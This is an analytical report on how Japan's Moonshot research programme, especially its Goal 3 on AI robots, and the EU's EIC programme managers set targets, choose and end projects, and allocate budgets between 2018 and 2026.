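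The fullest figures on cuts cover the two medical goals and appear in the minutes of the strategy council's meeting of 13 March 2026. Reviewers assessed eight Goal 7 projects in August 2025, and one, Makoto Nakanishi's on ageing cells, ended. Hirano, the director, moved five of its researchers to other projects, three of them to a new one on dementia. Goal 2 went from 154 research themes to 43, of which 18 aim at practical use by about 2030 and 25 are for the longer term. All five of its projects continued, though Sobue expected to replace about twenty principal investigators. Most of the cuts in Goal 2 therefore took place within projects, so a count of terminated projects would miss them.

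Committees sometimes pushed for less caution. The Goal 8 team had planned its first outdoor experiment for the goal's tenth year but brought it forward to January 2026, when aircraft dropped up to 30 kilograms of dry ice on each of four flights over Toyama Bay. A simulation had suggested that two aircraft spreading dry ice for 1.4 hours could cut peak rainfall by 18 per cent. Takaaki Umezawa, a business member of the strategy council, asked why the team could not run dozens of experiments a year, as American developers of self-driving cars had done with test vehicles. JST's representative replied that local governments had to agree first.

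### Objections and the government's reasons

The government chooses the goals, so a researcher whose idea fits none of the ten cannot take part. A goal that suits a cabinet paper may also make a poor research question. JST's representative for Goal 9 told the strategy council that "peace of mind" and "vitality" were vague everyday words, which the team had to translate into academic terms and divide among seven projects. Another member, Toshikazu Nambu, found the mixing of politics with research on happiness a little frightening. The representative pointed to the ethical guidelines the researchers must follow.

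The government argues that Japan faces problems such as ageing, disasters and climate change, which researchers left to themselves may not address together, and that an ambitious common aim attracts people. In an April 2025 briefing for applicants, JST added that rival countries were rapidly expanding such research and that Moonshot would tolerate failure. That promise has more substance than it had in ImPACT, which set no standard for how much failure was acceptable, because under Moonshot's portfolio rule a director can defend a failed project as one of several bets. This defence is weaker for Goal 2, where four of the five projects each cover a different group of diseases.

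The dates are a more serious weakness. Funding lasts ten years at most, so everyone now in charge will have finished well before 2050. Targets for 2030 partly make up for this. At the March 2026 meeting Tsuguya Fukui, a physician on the council, doubted that basic research could extend healthy life to 100 by 2040. Hirano answered with health ministry estimates that preventing all cancer and all dementia would add about 2.6 years of healthy life, when people now spend about ten years in poor health. He also said that measuring the programme's own effect would itself be a large research project. By his figures, preventing all cancer would lengthen men's lives by about four years but their healthy lives by only 2.8, so the years of poor health that Goal 7 is meant to reduce would increase.

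Money is concentrated among the managers but spread more widely below them. Goal 7 has ten managers, none of them women, and 217 co-investigators, of whom 38 are women. In Goal 2, women are about 30 per cent of all researchers but 11 per cent of principal investigators. The government responds that top researchers should lead and bring others in. Umezawa complained instead that Goal 7 had too little money and too few projects for the importance of its subject.

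Moonshot has done less about the lack of foreign researchers. Directors and managers can be of any nationality but must normally be based in Japan, as was already required of ImPACT's managers. The rules now also provide for AI-ENGAGE, a scheme in which agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and India together choose three-year joint projects.

The defence ministry has a newer research institute that reportedly recruits programme managers on the DARPA model. If so, it would have an advantage that ImPACT and Moonshot lacked, because the ministry could also buy what the managers produce.

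## Moonshot Goal 3 on AI robots, 2020–2026

Research on Moonshot Goal 3 began in December 2020 under Toshio Fukuda, a roboticist and former president of the engineers' association IEEE. Five years later the goal had a new director, new targets for 2030 and an entirely new set of managers. Review papers from those years show much of how this happened, and how it affected managers whose projects were going well.

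### The targets

CSTI wants robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people. It set three targets for 2050, each with an interim target for 2030. The table uses the English wording in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*.

| Area | Target for 2050 | Target for 2030, dropped in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Living with people | Robots that people feel comfortable with, that equal or exceed human physical abilities and that grow in harmony with human life | Robots that behave well with people under certain conditions and that over 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with |
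| Science | An automated system that thinks and acts in the natural sciences and aims to discover important principles and solutions | An automated system that aims to support such discovery on specific problems |
| Places where people can hardly work | Robots that make judgements and act by themselves | Robots that operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances |

Only the target on comfort has a number. Researchers could test it with a survey, but the wording does not specify whom to ask, what people would do with the robot or for how long. A care-home resident whom a robot has just lifted out of bed may answer differently from a visitor at a trade fair. The Japanese text is also weaker than the English, because it requires only that people feel nothing is amiss, which someone might say of a robot they would still not want at home. A small panel could not settle a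 close result. If exactly 90 per cent of the public accepted a robot, 95 or more out of 100 randomly chosen people would accept it about one time in seventeen. None of the reviews that JST published in 2025 reports a survey of this kind.

The science target has a different problem, because a system that "aims to" discover something can meet it without discovering anything. A better test would give the system and a conventional laboratory the same problem and count the experiments each needed. CSTI came close to this in its draft verdict of November 2025. It credited the goal with finding promising substances to make plants hardier, and with doing so more efficiently than earlier methods, but did not give the size of the gain.

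The target for dangerous places is the easiest to check. An evaluator could list the tasks, keep people off the site and count how often the supervisor had to step in. But CSTI did not specify the tasks or an acceptable number of interventions, so a single successful demonstration might have been enough to meet the target.

### Fukuda and his eleven managers

In *Moonshot Goal 3*, a slide talk for JST, Fukuda described partner robots that would stay with their owners from cradle to grave, watching over children and nursing the old. Other robots would make scientific discoveries, work in extreme environments and repair themselves. He expected two concepts to unify this work, and JST's web page for the goal, also titled *Moonshot Goal 3*, still explains them. In "coevolution", AI and robot technology improve each other's performance. In "self-organization", they change their own knowledge and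 functions to suit their environment.

Four managers started in December 2020: Shigeki Sugano, Keiji Nagatani, Yasuhisa Hirata and Kanako Harada, who had earlier run an ImPACT programme. Seven more joined later, and the table lists all eleven by budget. The budgets come from JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*, an outside review of the whole goal. The grades come from JST's *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）*, the final evaluation of the projects.

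| Manager | Project | Budget (¥ billion) | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuharu Kunii (Chuo University) | Swarms of small robots to explore lava tubes on the Moon | 5.36 | S |
| Yasuhisa Hirata (Tohoku University) | Assistive robots that adjust to each user | 4.46 | S |
| Shigeki Sugano (Waseda University) | A robot for housework and care | 4.17 | S |
| Keiji Nagatani (University of Tsukuba) | Construction robots for disaster sites | 2.79 | B |
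| Kanako Harada (University of Tokyo) | Robots that do scientific experiments with researchers | 2.71 | A |
| Kazuya Yoshida (Tohoku University) | Modular robots to build a lunar base | 2.18 | S |
| Yoshitaka Ushiku (Omron Sinic X) | AI that forms hypotheses and tests them | 1.78 | B |
| Shingo Shimoda (Nagoya University) | AI that prompts people to change their own behaviour | 0.99 | S |
| Munetaka Ueno (the space agency JAXA) | Places to live on the Moon and Mars | 0.96 | none |
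| Keisuke Morishima (Osaka University) | Living "cyborgs" that carry tiny sensors | 0.54 | none |
| Mihoko Otake (the research institute RIKEN) | Robots that help people work out their values and act on them | 0.37 | none |

The budgets add up to about ¥26.3 billion. Almost a third of that went to the three projects on the Moon and Mars, although the official targets do not mention space. Kunii received the largest sum for a project that ran for only three years.

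Moonshot's rules call for competing approaches, but most of Fukuda's projects had different purposes. If Nagatani's disaster robots failed, for example, Hirata's assistive robots could not take their place. The exceptions were the two lunar robot projects and the two on scientific discovery.

### A care robot and a robot scientist

Sugano's team built AIREC, the "AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care". A robot that helps someone out of bed has to be strong enough to bear the person's weight and gentle enough not to hurt them, so the team designed the body for contact with people. They controlled it with their own method, deep predictive learning, in which a neural network learns from demonstrations to predict what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register a moment later. The robot moves towards the predicted state and corrects itself when the sensor readings differ from the prediction.

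The evaluators gave the project the top grade, mainly because AIREC performed a variety of movements with a high success rate after little training. They did not publish the success rate, the number of trials or the amount of training data. CSTI's draft verdict says that the goal's prototypes for housework and nursing had worked "under specific conditions", so the results do not show how well AIREC would perform in an ordinary home.

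Harada's team tried to automate the whole cycle of an experiment:

1. AI proposes a hypothesis.
2. Motion software works out how the robot should carry out the experiment, and the robot does it.
3. AI analyses the result.
4. The analysis leads to a new hypothesis, and the cycle starts again.

The team used this loop to find new candidate biostimulants (substances that help plants grow or withstand stress) and growth media. The evaluators judged the planning and results broadly adequate and gave the project an A. As with AIREC, they reported no figures. The number of cycles the system needed and how often people had to intervene would matter, because a robot can also find good substances by trying a very large number of them.

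Ushiku's project worked towards the same science target. His team made compounds that AI had proposed, and got much better yields by running the chemicals through a continuous flow instead of mixing them in a flask. But the evaluators gave the project a B because it had not adequately shown how AI could replace or supplement a researcher's intuition in forming hypotheses, a step the 2050 target depends on.

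The evaluation of Shimoda's project also gives little detail. His team treated people with Parkinson's disease who had difficulty standing up and people with writer's cramp, and many patients improved to some extent. JST did not report how many patients took part or whether there was a comparison group. An S grade therefore reflects the evaluators' high opinion of the project but does not establish how well the treatment worked.

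### What the reviewers concluded

JST stopped some Goal 3 projects before the final evaluation. Under the procedure in JST's *令和5年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*, Fukuda and his advisers reviewed each project in fiscal year 2023, and proposals to stop one went to JST's Governing Committee. JST's *令和5年度プロジェクト事後評価について（目標３）* evaluates the stopped projects separately. These were presumably Ueno's, Morishima's and Otake's, which do not appear in the final evaluation two years later. The three had received ¥1.9 billion, about 7 per cent of the total.

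Fukuda and fourteen other evaluators graded the remaining eight projects on 8 and 9 September 2025. Five received an S, meaning they had carried out a sound plan and produced more than expected. Nagatani and Ushiku received the two B grades. In Nagatani's project, some of the work on landslides that block rivers had got no further than identifying the problems.

The outside reviewers were less satisfied. Five specialists from industry and universities assessed the goal as a whole on 2 October, and the Governing Committee completed the review on 27 November. The reviewers' overall rating was that the goal might miss some milestones or had not produced the expected results. They found a gap between Fukuda's concepts and his managers' research, and doubted that the managers had absorbed the concepts despite his frequent visits. They saw too little integration after five years, as many teams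 had concentrated on their own hardware and control software and good results stayed within single projects.

These verdicts do not necessarily conflict, because Fukuda's panel assessed whether each project had met its own milestones, while the outside reviewers assessed whether the projects formed a single programme. But Fukuda was grading work he had supervised, which is a reason to give the outside review more weight. That review also suggests that the director had less control than the rules imply, since his managers seem to have largely continued the research they had proposed.

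The reviewers praised some things without reservation, including the participation of eleven companies and the tests of Yoshida's robots at a mock lunar site in Germany. But they thought some teams had spent too much effort on near-term products when a Moonshot goal should look to 2050, though CSTI soon asked for nearly the opposite.

### Who changed the direction

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs the University of Tokyo's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, succeeded Fukuda on 1 December 2025. The main dates come from JST's *Announcing Call for Proposals for Project Managers under Moonshot Goal 3* (2025) and the review papers:

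- 28 October 2025: JST opens a call for new managers and names Kuniyoshi as the next director
- 28 November: CSTI decides to continue Goal 3 with new targets for 2030
- 1 December: Kuniyoshi takes over
- 7 January 2026: the call closes
- 21–23 March: the selectors interview candidates
- 15 May: JST announces the new managers

JST thus opened the call a month before CSTI formally decided whether the goal would continue. Kuniyoshi's briefing slides for applicants in October already contained the new 2030 targets, labelled as a draft, and CSTI adopted them. According to CSTI's minutes, the November meeting, chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, lasted 25 minutes and also covered three other goals. Cabinet Office officials draft such decisions in advance, and the full council can hardly have had time to reopen the matter.

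CSTI kept all three targets for 2050 but replaced the 2030 targets with two new ones. The first is a prototype of an autonomous, general-purpose humanoid robot that can, with human help, complete a series of specific tasks in specific places, such as a factory or a care home, and cope smoothly with changes. The prototype should be good enough for private investors to consider. The second is to lay the foundations for a humanoid that can handle any situation. The prototype target is easier to test than the old comfort target, because an observer can see whether the robot completes a task. But CSTI still has to decide how much human help to allow and whether an investor must actually put in money.

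In its draft verdict, CSTI gave three main reasons for choosing humanoids. Companies in the United States and China were already connecting generative AI to humanoids and testing them in factories and warehouses. Existing tools, objects and buildings were designed for the human body, so a robot with a similar shape could use them without alterations. Japan, with its strength in robotics and its shortage of workers, ought to lead in putting such robots to use. The first reason is weak for a programme that is supposed to support research nobody else would attempt. By contrast, the evaluators had praised the concept of Hirata's assistive robots as unique in the world.

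Kuniyoshi's instructions to applicants, *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, take their emphasis on humanoids from the revised research concept, which ministries write. The papers do not show whether he helped to draft it. Within the concept's limits, he chose to split the call into three categories of project, reserve at least one large project for a team led mainly by young researchers, and define the aim as "True General-purpose Autonomy", which excludes robots that need retraining for each new task.

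The director's example is dressing someone. The robot has to understand the request, take clothes from a drawer, spread them out, help the person into them and fasten the buttons. It also has to cope if the clothes are in the wrong place, a sleeve is inside out or a button comes undone. Applicants could choose their own tasks but had to state the conditions and disturbances their robot would face. The director's test is stricter than the old 2030 targets.

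### What happened to the existing managers

All eight remaining projects ended in November 2025, including the five with S grades. Kuniyoshi and his outside experts selected fourteen managers, none of whom had been among Fukuda's eleven. JST published only the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the old managers applied again.

The projects all had planned end dates, so JST broke no promise to these managers. The four original projects had run for five years. Kunii, Ushiku, Shimoda and Yoshida had each had three years or less, although Moonshot funding can last ten. Goal 2 kept all five of its projects, but in Goal 3 good grades did not entitle a manager to a second term.

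CSTI also asked that the teams pass to a generation able to lead the research after the programme ends, at the latest by the outside review in the eighth year, and suggested a new call as one option. In announcing the new managers, JST (2026) attributes the new projects to the change of director. Both explanations may be right, and neither depends on how well the old managers had done.

One project, AIREC, continues at Waseda University under a slightly different title and is now run by Tetsuya Ogata. Other teams must find new funding. JST's evaluators encouraged Harada and Ushiku to continue their work with companies, and expected Nagatani to carry on through a planned consortium of universities, firms and public bodies.

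The reversal shows that managers in Goal 3 could decide how to do their research, but not whether the programme would continue to support it. Fukuda apparently could not get his managers to follow his concept. The ministries and CSTI changed the topic, JST replaced the managers, and Kuniyoshi chose the form of the new portfolio and led the selection.

### Fourteen new projects

Kuniyoshi reviewed the 53 applications with seven outside experts. One of them, Hiroki Murakami of the engineering company IHI, had also been on the team that reviewed Fukuda's programme.

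| Category | What a project covers | Maximum budget | Applications | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | A robot's body and intelligence together | ¥3 billion over five years | 11 | 3 |
| Specialised | Either the body or the intelligence | ¥1 billion over five years | 23 | 4 |
| Elemental | Small, exploratory work on new ideas | ¥100 million over three years | 19 | 7 |

If every project received its maximum, direct costs would total ¥13.7 billion. That is about half of what the first phase spent, though the first-phase figure may also include overheads. The elemental projects run until the end of November 2028. Reviewers will assess them between April and September of that year and may extend promising ones by two years or merge them with larger projects.

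The three integrated projects went to Ogata, Kento Kawaharazuka of the University of Tokyo and Kensuke Harada of the University of Osaka. Ogata wants AIREC to change an adult's incontinence pad by 2030, which involves turning, wiping and dressing the patient. Kawaharazuka wants a robot that people can teach by hand, by example or in words, and that can pass its skills on to other robots. His trial tasks are moving house and unfamiliar housework. Kensuke Harada is building a humanoid for construction sites and factories. It will attach loads to cranes and inspect test pieces.

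Kawaharazuka is a lecturer at the centre that Kuniyoshi directs. JST required applicants to declare conflicts of interest with the programme director, his deputy and the advisers, but did not say in its announcement whether Kuniyoshi withdrew from judging Kawaharazuka's application. Kawaharazuka may well have had one of the best proposals, and Kuniyoshi had promised a place for young leaders, but a project that can cost ¥3 billion deserves a public explanation.

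The smaller projects are more varied. Sho Sakaino of the University of Tsukuba aims to automate at least ten irregular tasks in food production, logistics and farming, and to teach a robot a new task within a day. Mitsuhiro Hayashibe of Tohoku University is adding a sense of touch to a harvesting robot from the car-parts maker Denso. In the elemental category, Fumiya Iida of the University of Tokyo plans to cover a humanoid's whole body with touch sensors by 2028, and Natsue Yoshimura of the Institute of Science Tokyo is looking for signals in the body that show when a helper's push feels comfortable.

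All fourteen managers work at universities, although Kuniyoshi had invited companies to lead specialised projects. None of the projects is about the Moon or devoted to scientific discovery, even though the goal's 2050 target for automated discovery still stands.

Kuniyoshi presented the new portfolio to the strategy council on 14 July 2026. *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (國吉, 2026), his report to that meeting, also set targets for the robots. In 2028 they should complete at least one task that no earlier robot could do, despite some disturbance. In 2030 a prototype should complete tasks at two or more kinds of workplace, with human help. More than half of the managers are in their forties or younger.

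He also said that American developers rely on simulation and on making their own parts, while Chinese developers collect large amounts of data from real robots and produce them cheaply. Goal 3 would instead compete by building robots that learn on the spot from little data and are safe to touch. This is a reasonable choice for a smaller programme, but it will work only if learning from little data catches up with methods that use far more. Kuniyoshi cited forecasts that humanoid sales could grow from about $1.5 billion in 2025 to nearly $9 trillion in 2050. That would require growth of 41.5 per cent a year, and the 2025 figure assumes a price of $100,000 per robot.

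The strategy council approved the plans but said Goal 3 needed more money and closer links with other public and private work. Kuniyoshi had proposed adding more prototypes, more AI researchers, and projects on robots that keep working when communications fail and on artificial muscles that include living tissue. By 23 July the Cabinet Office was listing additional topics, prototypes and AI researchers as uses for a supplementary budget, without giving an amount. The new managers were due to meet for the first time in August. Kuniyoshi can revise any project's plan and budget at the 2028 review, or sooner if technology abroad or government policy changes.

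## How the EIC created programme managers and how they choose projects, 2018–2021

The European Union began its own version of the ARPA model in 2018, the year CSTI's expert members called for Moonshot. This was the EIC pilot, run within Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The pilot combined an existing scheme for small companies with one for research on "future and emerging technologies". By the EIC's own count, the pilot and these older schemes supported over 5,700 companies and 430 research projects. The full EIC opened in March 2021 with €10.1 billion to spend by 2027.

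The EIC has three main funding schemes. An early draft of its first work programme, the European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2020), gives the usual maximum amounts.

- **Pathfinder** pays for early research on new technologies, with grants of up to €3 million, or €4 million for some topics.
- **Transition** helps teams turn results from earlier EU projects into something that works outside the laboratory, with grants of up to €2.5 million.
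- **Accelerator** supports small companies with grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of €0.5–15 million, usually in return for shares.

Programme managers have the most influence in Pathfinder. Part of its money goes through an open call, where researchers can propose work in any field. The rest goes to Pathfinder Challenges, which are calls on topics that programme managers typically propose.

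### What the expert group proposed

The Commission asked ten outside experts, chaired by Lars Frølund of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how an organisation like DARPA could work within the EU. Their report, *Implementing the pro-active management of the EIC pathfinder* (European Commission, November 2020), covers only Pathfinder.

The group wanted the EIC to become a "hands-on" agency. It argued that in most European schemes, researchers who win a grant carry out their plan with little further discussion of its direction. An EIC manager would instead set a goal, assemble a portfolio of projects, follow them closely, and redirect or end those that could not deliver results. The group took this model from DARPA and ARPA-E but advised adapting it to EU law and the EIC's own practices.

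The group cited ARPA-E's record since 2009 as evidence. The agency had spent $2.4 billion on 875 projects, which had led to 86 new companies. Only 161 of the projects had attracted private money, over $3.3 billion in total. The group gave no figures for a comparable agency without such managers, so the record does not show how much the managers contributed.

The proposed approval process was short. The manager would outline an idea to the EIC's advisory board and the member states' committee, then develop it by answering ten questions adapted from the Heilmeier Catechism. The manager would then give a 30-minute presentation to the agency's director, who would decide within a day or two. The first project was to receive its money within three months of that decision. This was optimistic, since the group expected contract negotiations alone to take just under two months, and Ranka estimates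 that they take about six months at DARPA.

Outside experts would rank the proposals, but the manager would draw up the portfolio. The director was to overrule the manager only if something had gone seriously wrong in the evaluation. The manager would then agree milestones with each team in person and review progress every quarter, using a traffic-light chart for technology, spending and steps towards the market.

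If a project was failing, the manager could recommend ending it, but the director would first send a letter asking for a plan to fix it. To limit the harm, the group suggested stopping projects at the end of an academic term or leaving enough money for doctoral students to finish. Any remaining money would go to other projects in the same portfolio. The director would also hold back about 10 per cent of the budget for small extra calls that a manager could use to fill gaps.

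### What the EIC adopted

The EIC followed the group's advice on reviews and portfolios more closely than its advice on who should decide. The legal basis is *Council Decision (EU) 2021/764*, which the Council of the European Union adopted on 10 May 2021. The table compares the proposals with this law and the agency's 2021 rules.

| What the group proposed | What the EIC did |
|---|---|
| Managers report directly to the agency's director | Managers report to the head of a Programme Managers' Office |
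| The director approves each new programme | The Commission adopts the topics in a yearly work programme, which member states can block |
| The manager draws up the portfolio | The manager advises the outside experts who select it |
| Managers review milestones and recommend changes or termination | Adopted |
| Promising projects can receive extra money | Adopted, through additional grants |
| Money from a stopped project stays in its portfolio | The money can go to any other EIC activity |

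The EIC's adoption of some of the group's proposals does not prove that the group was influential, because the draft legislation already provided for programme managers, milestones and the power to end projects, as the group acknowledged. The EIC did not adopt the group's most distinctive proposal, which was to let one director approve a programme, as DARPA does.

The ten questions had a smaller role than the group intended. The group had suggested in a footnote that candidates for programme manager might also answer them, and the EIC's first public recruitment notice used a similar but shorter list. Applicants had to explain the opportunity, why it had arisen now, what was holding back progress, what the impact might be and why they should lead the programme.

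### The first managers and their contracts

Iordanis Arzimanoglou, the first programme manager for a specific field, started in mid-2020 and was responsible for health and biotechnology. According to Science Business, DARPA's programme managers were the model for his job. By 26 March 2021 there were three others: Enric Claverol-Tinturé for medical devices, Francesco Matteucci for energy and environmental materials, and Antonio Marco Pantaleo for energy systems. *EIC Programme Managers and proactive management* (Van de Velde, 2021) introduced all four to applicants.

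The EU agency that runs the EIC's calls and grants is the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA), which the Commission set up in February 2021. Later that year it advertised for up to six more managers. The terms are in EISMEA's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2021):

- a two-year contract in Brussels, renewable up to a maximum of four years
- citizenship of an EU country
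- at least ten years' professional experience
- no Challenges on military technology or nuclear energy

The job is full-time, whereas most of ImPACT's managers served part-time.

Candidates submitted up to six slides on a Challenge they would like to run and a video of up to four minutes. Shortlisted candidates then pitched the idea in an interview. Unlike ImPACT's selectors, EISMEA committed only to the person, and the idea still had to pass through the work programme. In April 2022 the agency announced four more managers, including the first two women, bringing the total to eight (European Innovation Council, 2022).

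Programme managers work for EISMEA, the agency that carries out the programme for the Commission. EISMEA reports to five Commission departments, the most important of which is the research department. The Commission also appoints the EIC Board, whose 15 to 20 independent members come from business, research and investment. The Board advises the Commission on strategy, the work programme, portfolios and the kind of managers to hire. Managers help the Board to identify new technologies, but the Board has no power to approve a manager's programme.

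The EIC's rules on conflicts of interest are less specific than ImPACT's list of ties that required approval. The law makes the Commission responsible for preventing conflicts and breaches of confidentiality under its general staff rules. EISMEA told candidates to expect "specific measures" but did not list them in the notice. The EIC has less need of a list like ImPACT's when choosing teams, because a manager cannot simply award a grant to a former colleague. But EISMEA advertised the post as a stepping stone to start-ups and investment funds, so a manager could leave for a company in the field they had supported, as Benjamin Mann did after DARPA.

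### From a topic to a signed grant

A programme manager looks for topics by following research and investment, studying existing EIC projects and talking to researchers and companies. This search has no fixed length. A successful topic becomes a Challenge, usually with €20–40 million in funding.

The manager's topic then has to enter the work programme. The EIC Board advises on the draft, and the Commission puts it to a committee of member-state representatives, where a large enough majority of governments can block it. For the first work programme, this stage took more than fifteen weeks, from 27 November 2020, when the Commission circulated a draft for comment, to 17 March 2021, when it adopted the final text, the European Commission's *EIC Work Programme 2021* (2021). The calls still depended on legislation that governments adopted in May. The pilot's advisory board gave the advice because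 the permanent Board did not yet exist. The Commission announced the permanent Board's first members in November 2021, as the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches the European Innovation Council Board with 20 leading innovators* (2021) reports.

The draft contained five Challenges, on machine awareness, brain tissue, cell and gene therapy, green hydrogen and engineered living materials. The first was outside all four managers' fields, so managers were probably not the only source of topics. The Commission also considered EU policy priorities and the views of outside experts and other interested groups.

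EISMEA opened the Pathfinder Challenge calls on 15 June 2021, three months after the work programme's adoption. In *The Pathfinder Challenge calls worth €132 million are open* (2021), it promised a "carefully crafted portfolio" for each Challenge. The November draft had planned a deadline of 27 October, which would have given teams about nineteen weeks to apply, more than twice as long as DARPA typically allows. Horizonte Europa counted 403 eligible proposals, about 80 for each Challenge.

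Outside experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact and quality of implementation. Excellence covers how new the idea is and whether the method is plausible. It counts for 60 per cent of the total, and a proposal must score at least 4 on it to pass, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation form (HE Pathfinder Challenges)* (2021).

Next, an evaluation committee selects a portfolio from the proposals that have passed. Accounts of the manager's part in this differ. Under the law, managers "provide opinion" to the committee. The European Innovation Council's *About EIC Programme Managers* gives them a key role and describes them as selecting the projects together with the experts. Sassen's agency presentation, *EIC Programme Managers*, describes them as guiding the panel. None of these accounts gives the manager the final decision, though a persuasive manager could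 have a great deal of influence under any of them.

Business Finland (2021) told applicants to Pathfinder's open call to expect a result five months after the deadline. Four experts would assess each proposal, and applicants would have seven days to reply to their comments before a committee met. If Challenges took equally long and contracts another two months, the first grants would have been ready in late May 2022, about fourteen months after the work programme's adoption. By then Arzimanoglou would have served nearly two of the four years allowed to a manager.

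Member states have a second chance to object before the grants are signed, a step with no equivalent at DARPA. Any EIC grant of €2.5 million or more needs a Commission decision under the same committee procedure as the work programme. The 42 Challenge grants from 2021 averaged €3.5 million, so most of them probably needed this approval.

Once the projects are running, the manager brings the teams together to agree on joint work, such as sharing data, studying the market and meeting investors. The plans for the 2021 portfolios appeared on 29 November 2023, more than two years after the calls opened, according to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Programme Managers unveil strategic plans for the first Pathfinder challenge portfolios* (2023), though the teams may have been cooperating before then. The projects had agreed the plans' objectives and activities among themselves, according to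 UKRO's *EIC Programme Managers Present Strategic Plans for the First Pathfinder Challenge Portfolios*, so the manager had to persuade teams that already had their grants.

The manager also reviews each project against its milestones, sometimes with outside experts. A review can lead to a change of direction, a new schedule or the end of the project. EISMEA describes the manager as "advising" on whether projects should continue, so the formal decision belongs to the agency. Under the law, a significant number of projects are expected to stop early because the research is risky.

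### How a lower score can win

Suppose a Challenge on making hydrogen has €12 million, enough for three grants of €4 million. Of the five teams that apply, three want to split water with light and a catalyst, one wants to use bacteria, and one wants to use high heat. The scores below are invented. Excellence counts for 60 per cent of the score, and the example assumes that impact and implementation count for 20 per cent each and that every team passes on both.

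| Proposal | Excellence | Impact | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| B, light | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C, light | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| D, bacteria | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| E, heat | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 |

A committee that funded strictly by rank would choose A, B and C, and the whole Challenge would depend on light. If the catalysts corroded within days, all three projects could fail. The manager can argue for A, B and D instead.

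Another example with invented numbers shows when this argument is good. Suppose the light method has a 50 per cent chance of being able to work at all and, if it can, each light team has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. C's chance is then 20 per cent. D's chance is only 15 per cent, but D does not depend on the light method.

- With A, B and C, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 39 per cent.
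- With A and B alone, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 32 per cent.
- Adding D to A and B raises it to 1 − 0.68 × 0.85, or about 42 per cent.

D is less likely to succeed than C but adds more to the portfolio. If D's chance were below about 11 per cent, C would be the better choice. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely for early research, so the committee has to rely on the manager's judgement or its own.

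E has a higher total than D, but the EIC manager cannot choose it, however well it would fit the portfolio, because it scored below 4 on excellence. A DARPA manager who believed in E's heat method could still put it on the list for the director. The EIC manager also has to convince the committee that D belongs in the portfolio, for reasons that fit criteria applicants could know in advance. If nobody had proposed bacteria, an ImPACT manager could have asked a suitable laboratory to join, but the EIC manager could not.

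These limits protect applicants from favouritism. Team C loses to a lower-scored rival, which would look suspect if one official had decided it in private. The committee makes favouritism less likely, but it may also reject an unusual proposal that only the manager finds convincing.

### The five decisions in the EIC and ImPACT

| Decision | ImPACT manager | EIC manager, in a Pathfinder Challenge |
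|---|---|---|
| Topic | Proposes a programme under one of five broad themes; councils approve it | Proposes a topic; the Board advises, and the Commission adopts it unless member states block it |
| Teams | Chooses institutions without an open call; the Promotion Council approves partners with ties to the manager and partners abroad | Advises the committee that selects from an open call; member states can object to larger grants |
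| Money | Divides the programme's budget among institutions | Has no budget to divide; can help projects to obtain additional grants |
| Change | Speeds up, slows down or redirects research | Reviews milestones and recommends changes to the agency |
| Termination | Stops individual projects | Recommends ending a project; the agency decides |

Under the formal rules, an EIC manager has less discretion than an ImPACT manager over each of the five decisions. The difference is smallest in choosing the topic, which required higher-level approval in both programmes. The agency must also follow a formal procedure to change or end a grant, which ImPACT's flexible contracts were meant to avoid.

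An EIC manager, however, influences more projects. An ImPACT manager had one programme, while an EIC manager can suggest a new Challenge each year and invite projects from Pathfinder's open call to join a portfolio. In 2021 the open call awarded €183.1 million to 60 projects, compared with €146.9 million for the Challenges. Managers can recommend changes to the open-call projects, but the researchers chose the topics. In Transition and Accelerator, the manager attends the selection juries only as an observer who can offer technical knowledge.

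## EIC programme managers at work, 2021–2026

The EIC had nine programme managers by October 2022 and ten by the middle of 2024, and in the second half of 2025 it listed managers for nine fields, from semiconductors to food. The number of managers had barely changed, but the EIC kept adding projects. By July 2025 it had supported nearly 600 research projects and 700 companies, according to *Towards an expanded and enhanced EIC* (2025), in which the EIC Board asked for more money and stronger managers. When the Commission adopted the EIC's work programme for 2027, the totals were nearly 700 projects and more than 800 companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €1.8 billion deep tech plan, boosts women-led innovation schemes*.

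### Twenty projects or three hundred

Michiel Scheffer, president of the EIC Board, told Science|Business that the ten managers oversaw between 20 and 300 projects each, which he said could be "quite problematic". A manager who works 220 days a year and does nothing else has eleven days a year for each of 20 projects, but less than six hours for each of 300, which is too little for close supervision. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2020 wanted managers to review every project each quarter. With 300 projects, that means 1,200 reviews a year, or more than five every working day.

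Scheffer's upper figure of 300 probably includes companies, since it would otherwise be about half of all the research projects the EIC had supported by mid-2025. A manager may only need to introduce a company to investors, and other EISMEA staff handle contracts and payments. The workload is therefore lighter than it appears, but managers still have little time for the close contact with teams expected under the ARPA model.

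Jackel's figures for his DARPA programmes imply 10 to 20 funded teams in each, so a manager with three such programmes would have 30 to 60 teams. Some EIC managers have no more than that, while the busiest have five to ten times as many. The comparison is rough because it relies on one manager's recollections and DARPA programmes vary widely in size.

Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2024), economists from Bocconi University in Milan, the Toulouse School of Economics and the CESifo research network in Munich, made the same criticism in *EU Innovation Policy*. They compared the EIC with the American ARPA agencies, which have hundreds of managers between them, and argued that the number of projects and the range of subjects limit an EIC manager more than the amount of money does. One person cannot be an expert in everything from batteries to hydrogen, and a team of nine or ten leaves many fields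 without an expert.

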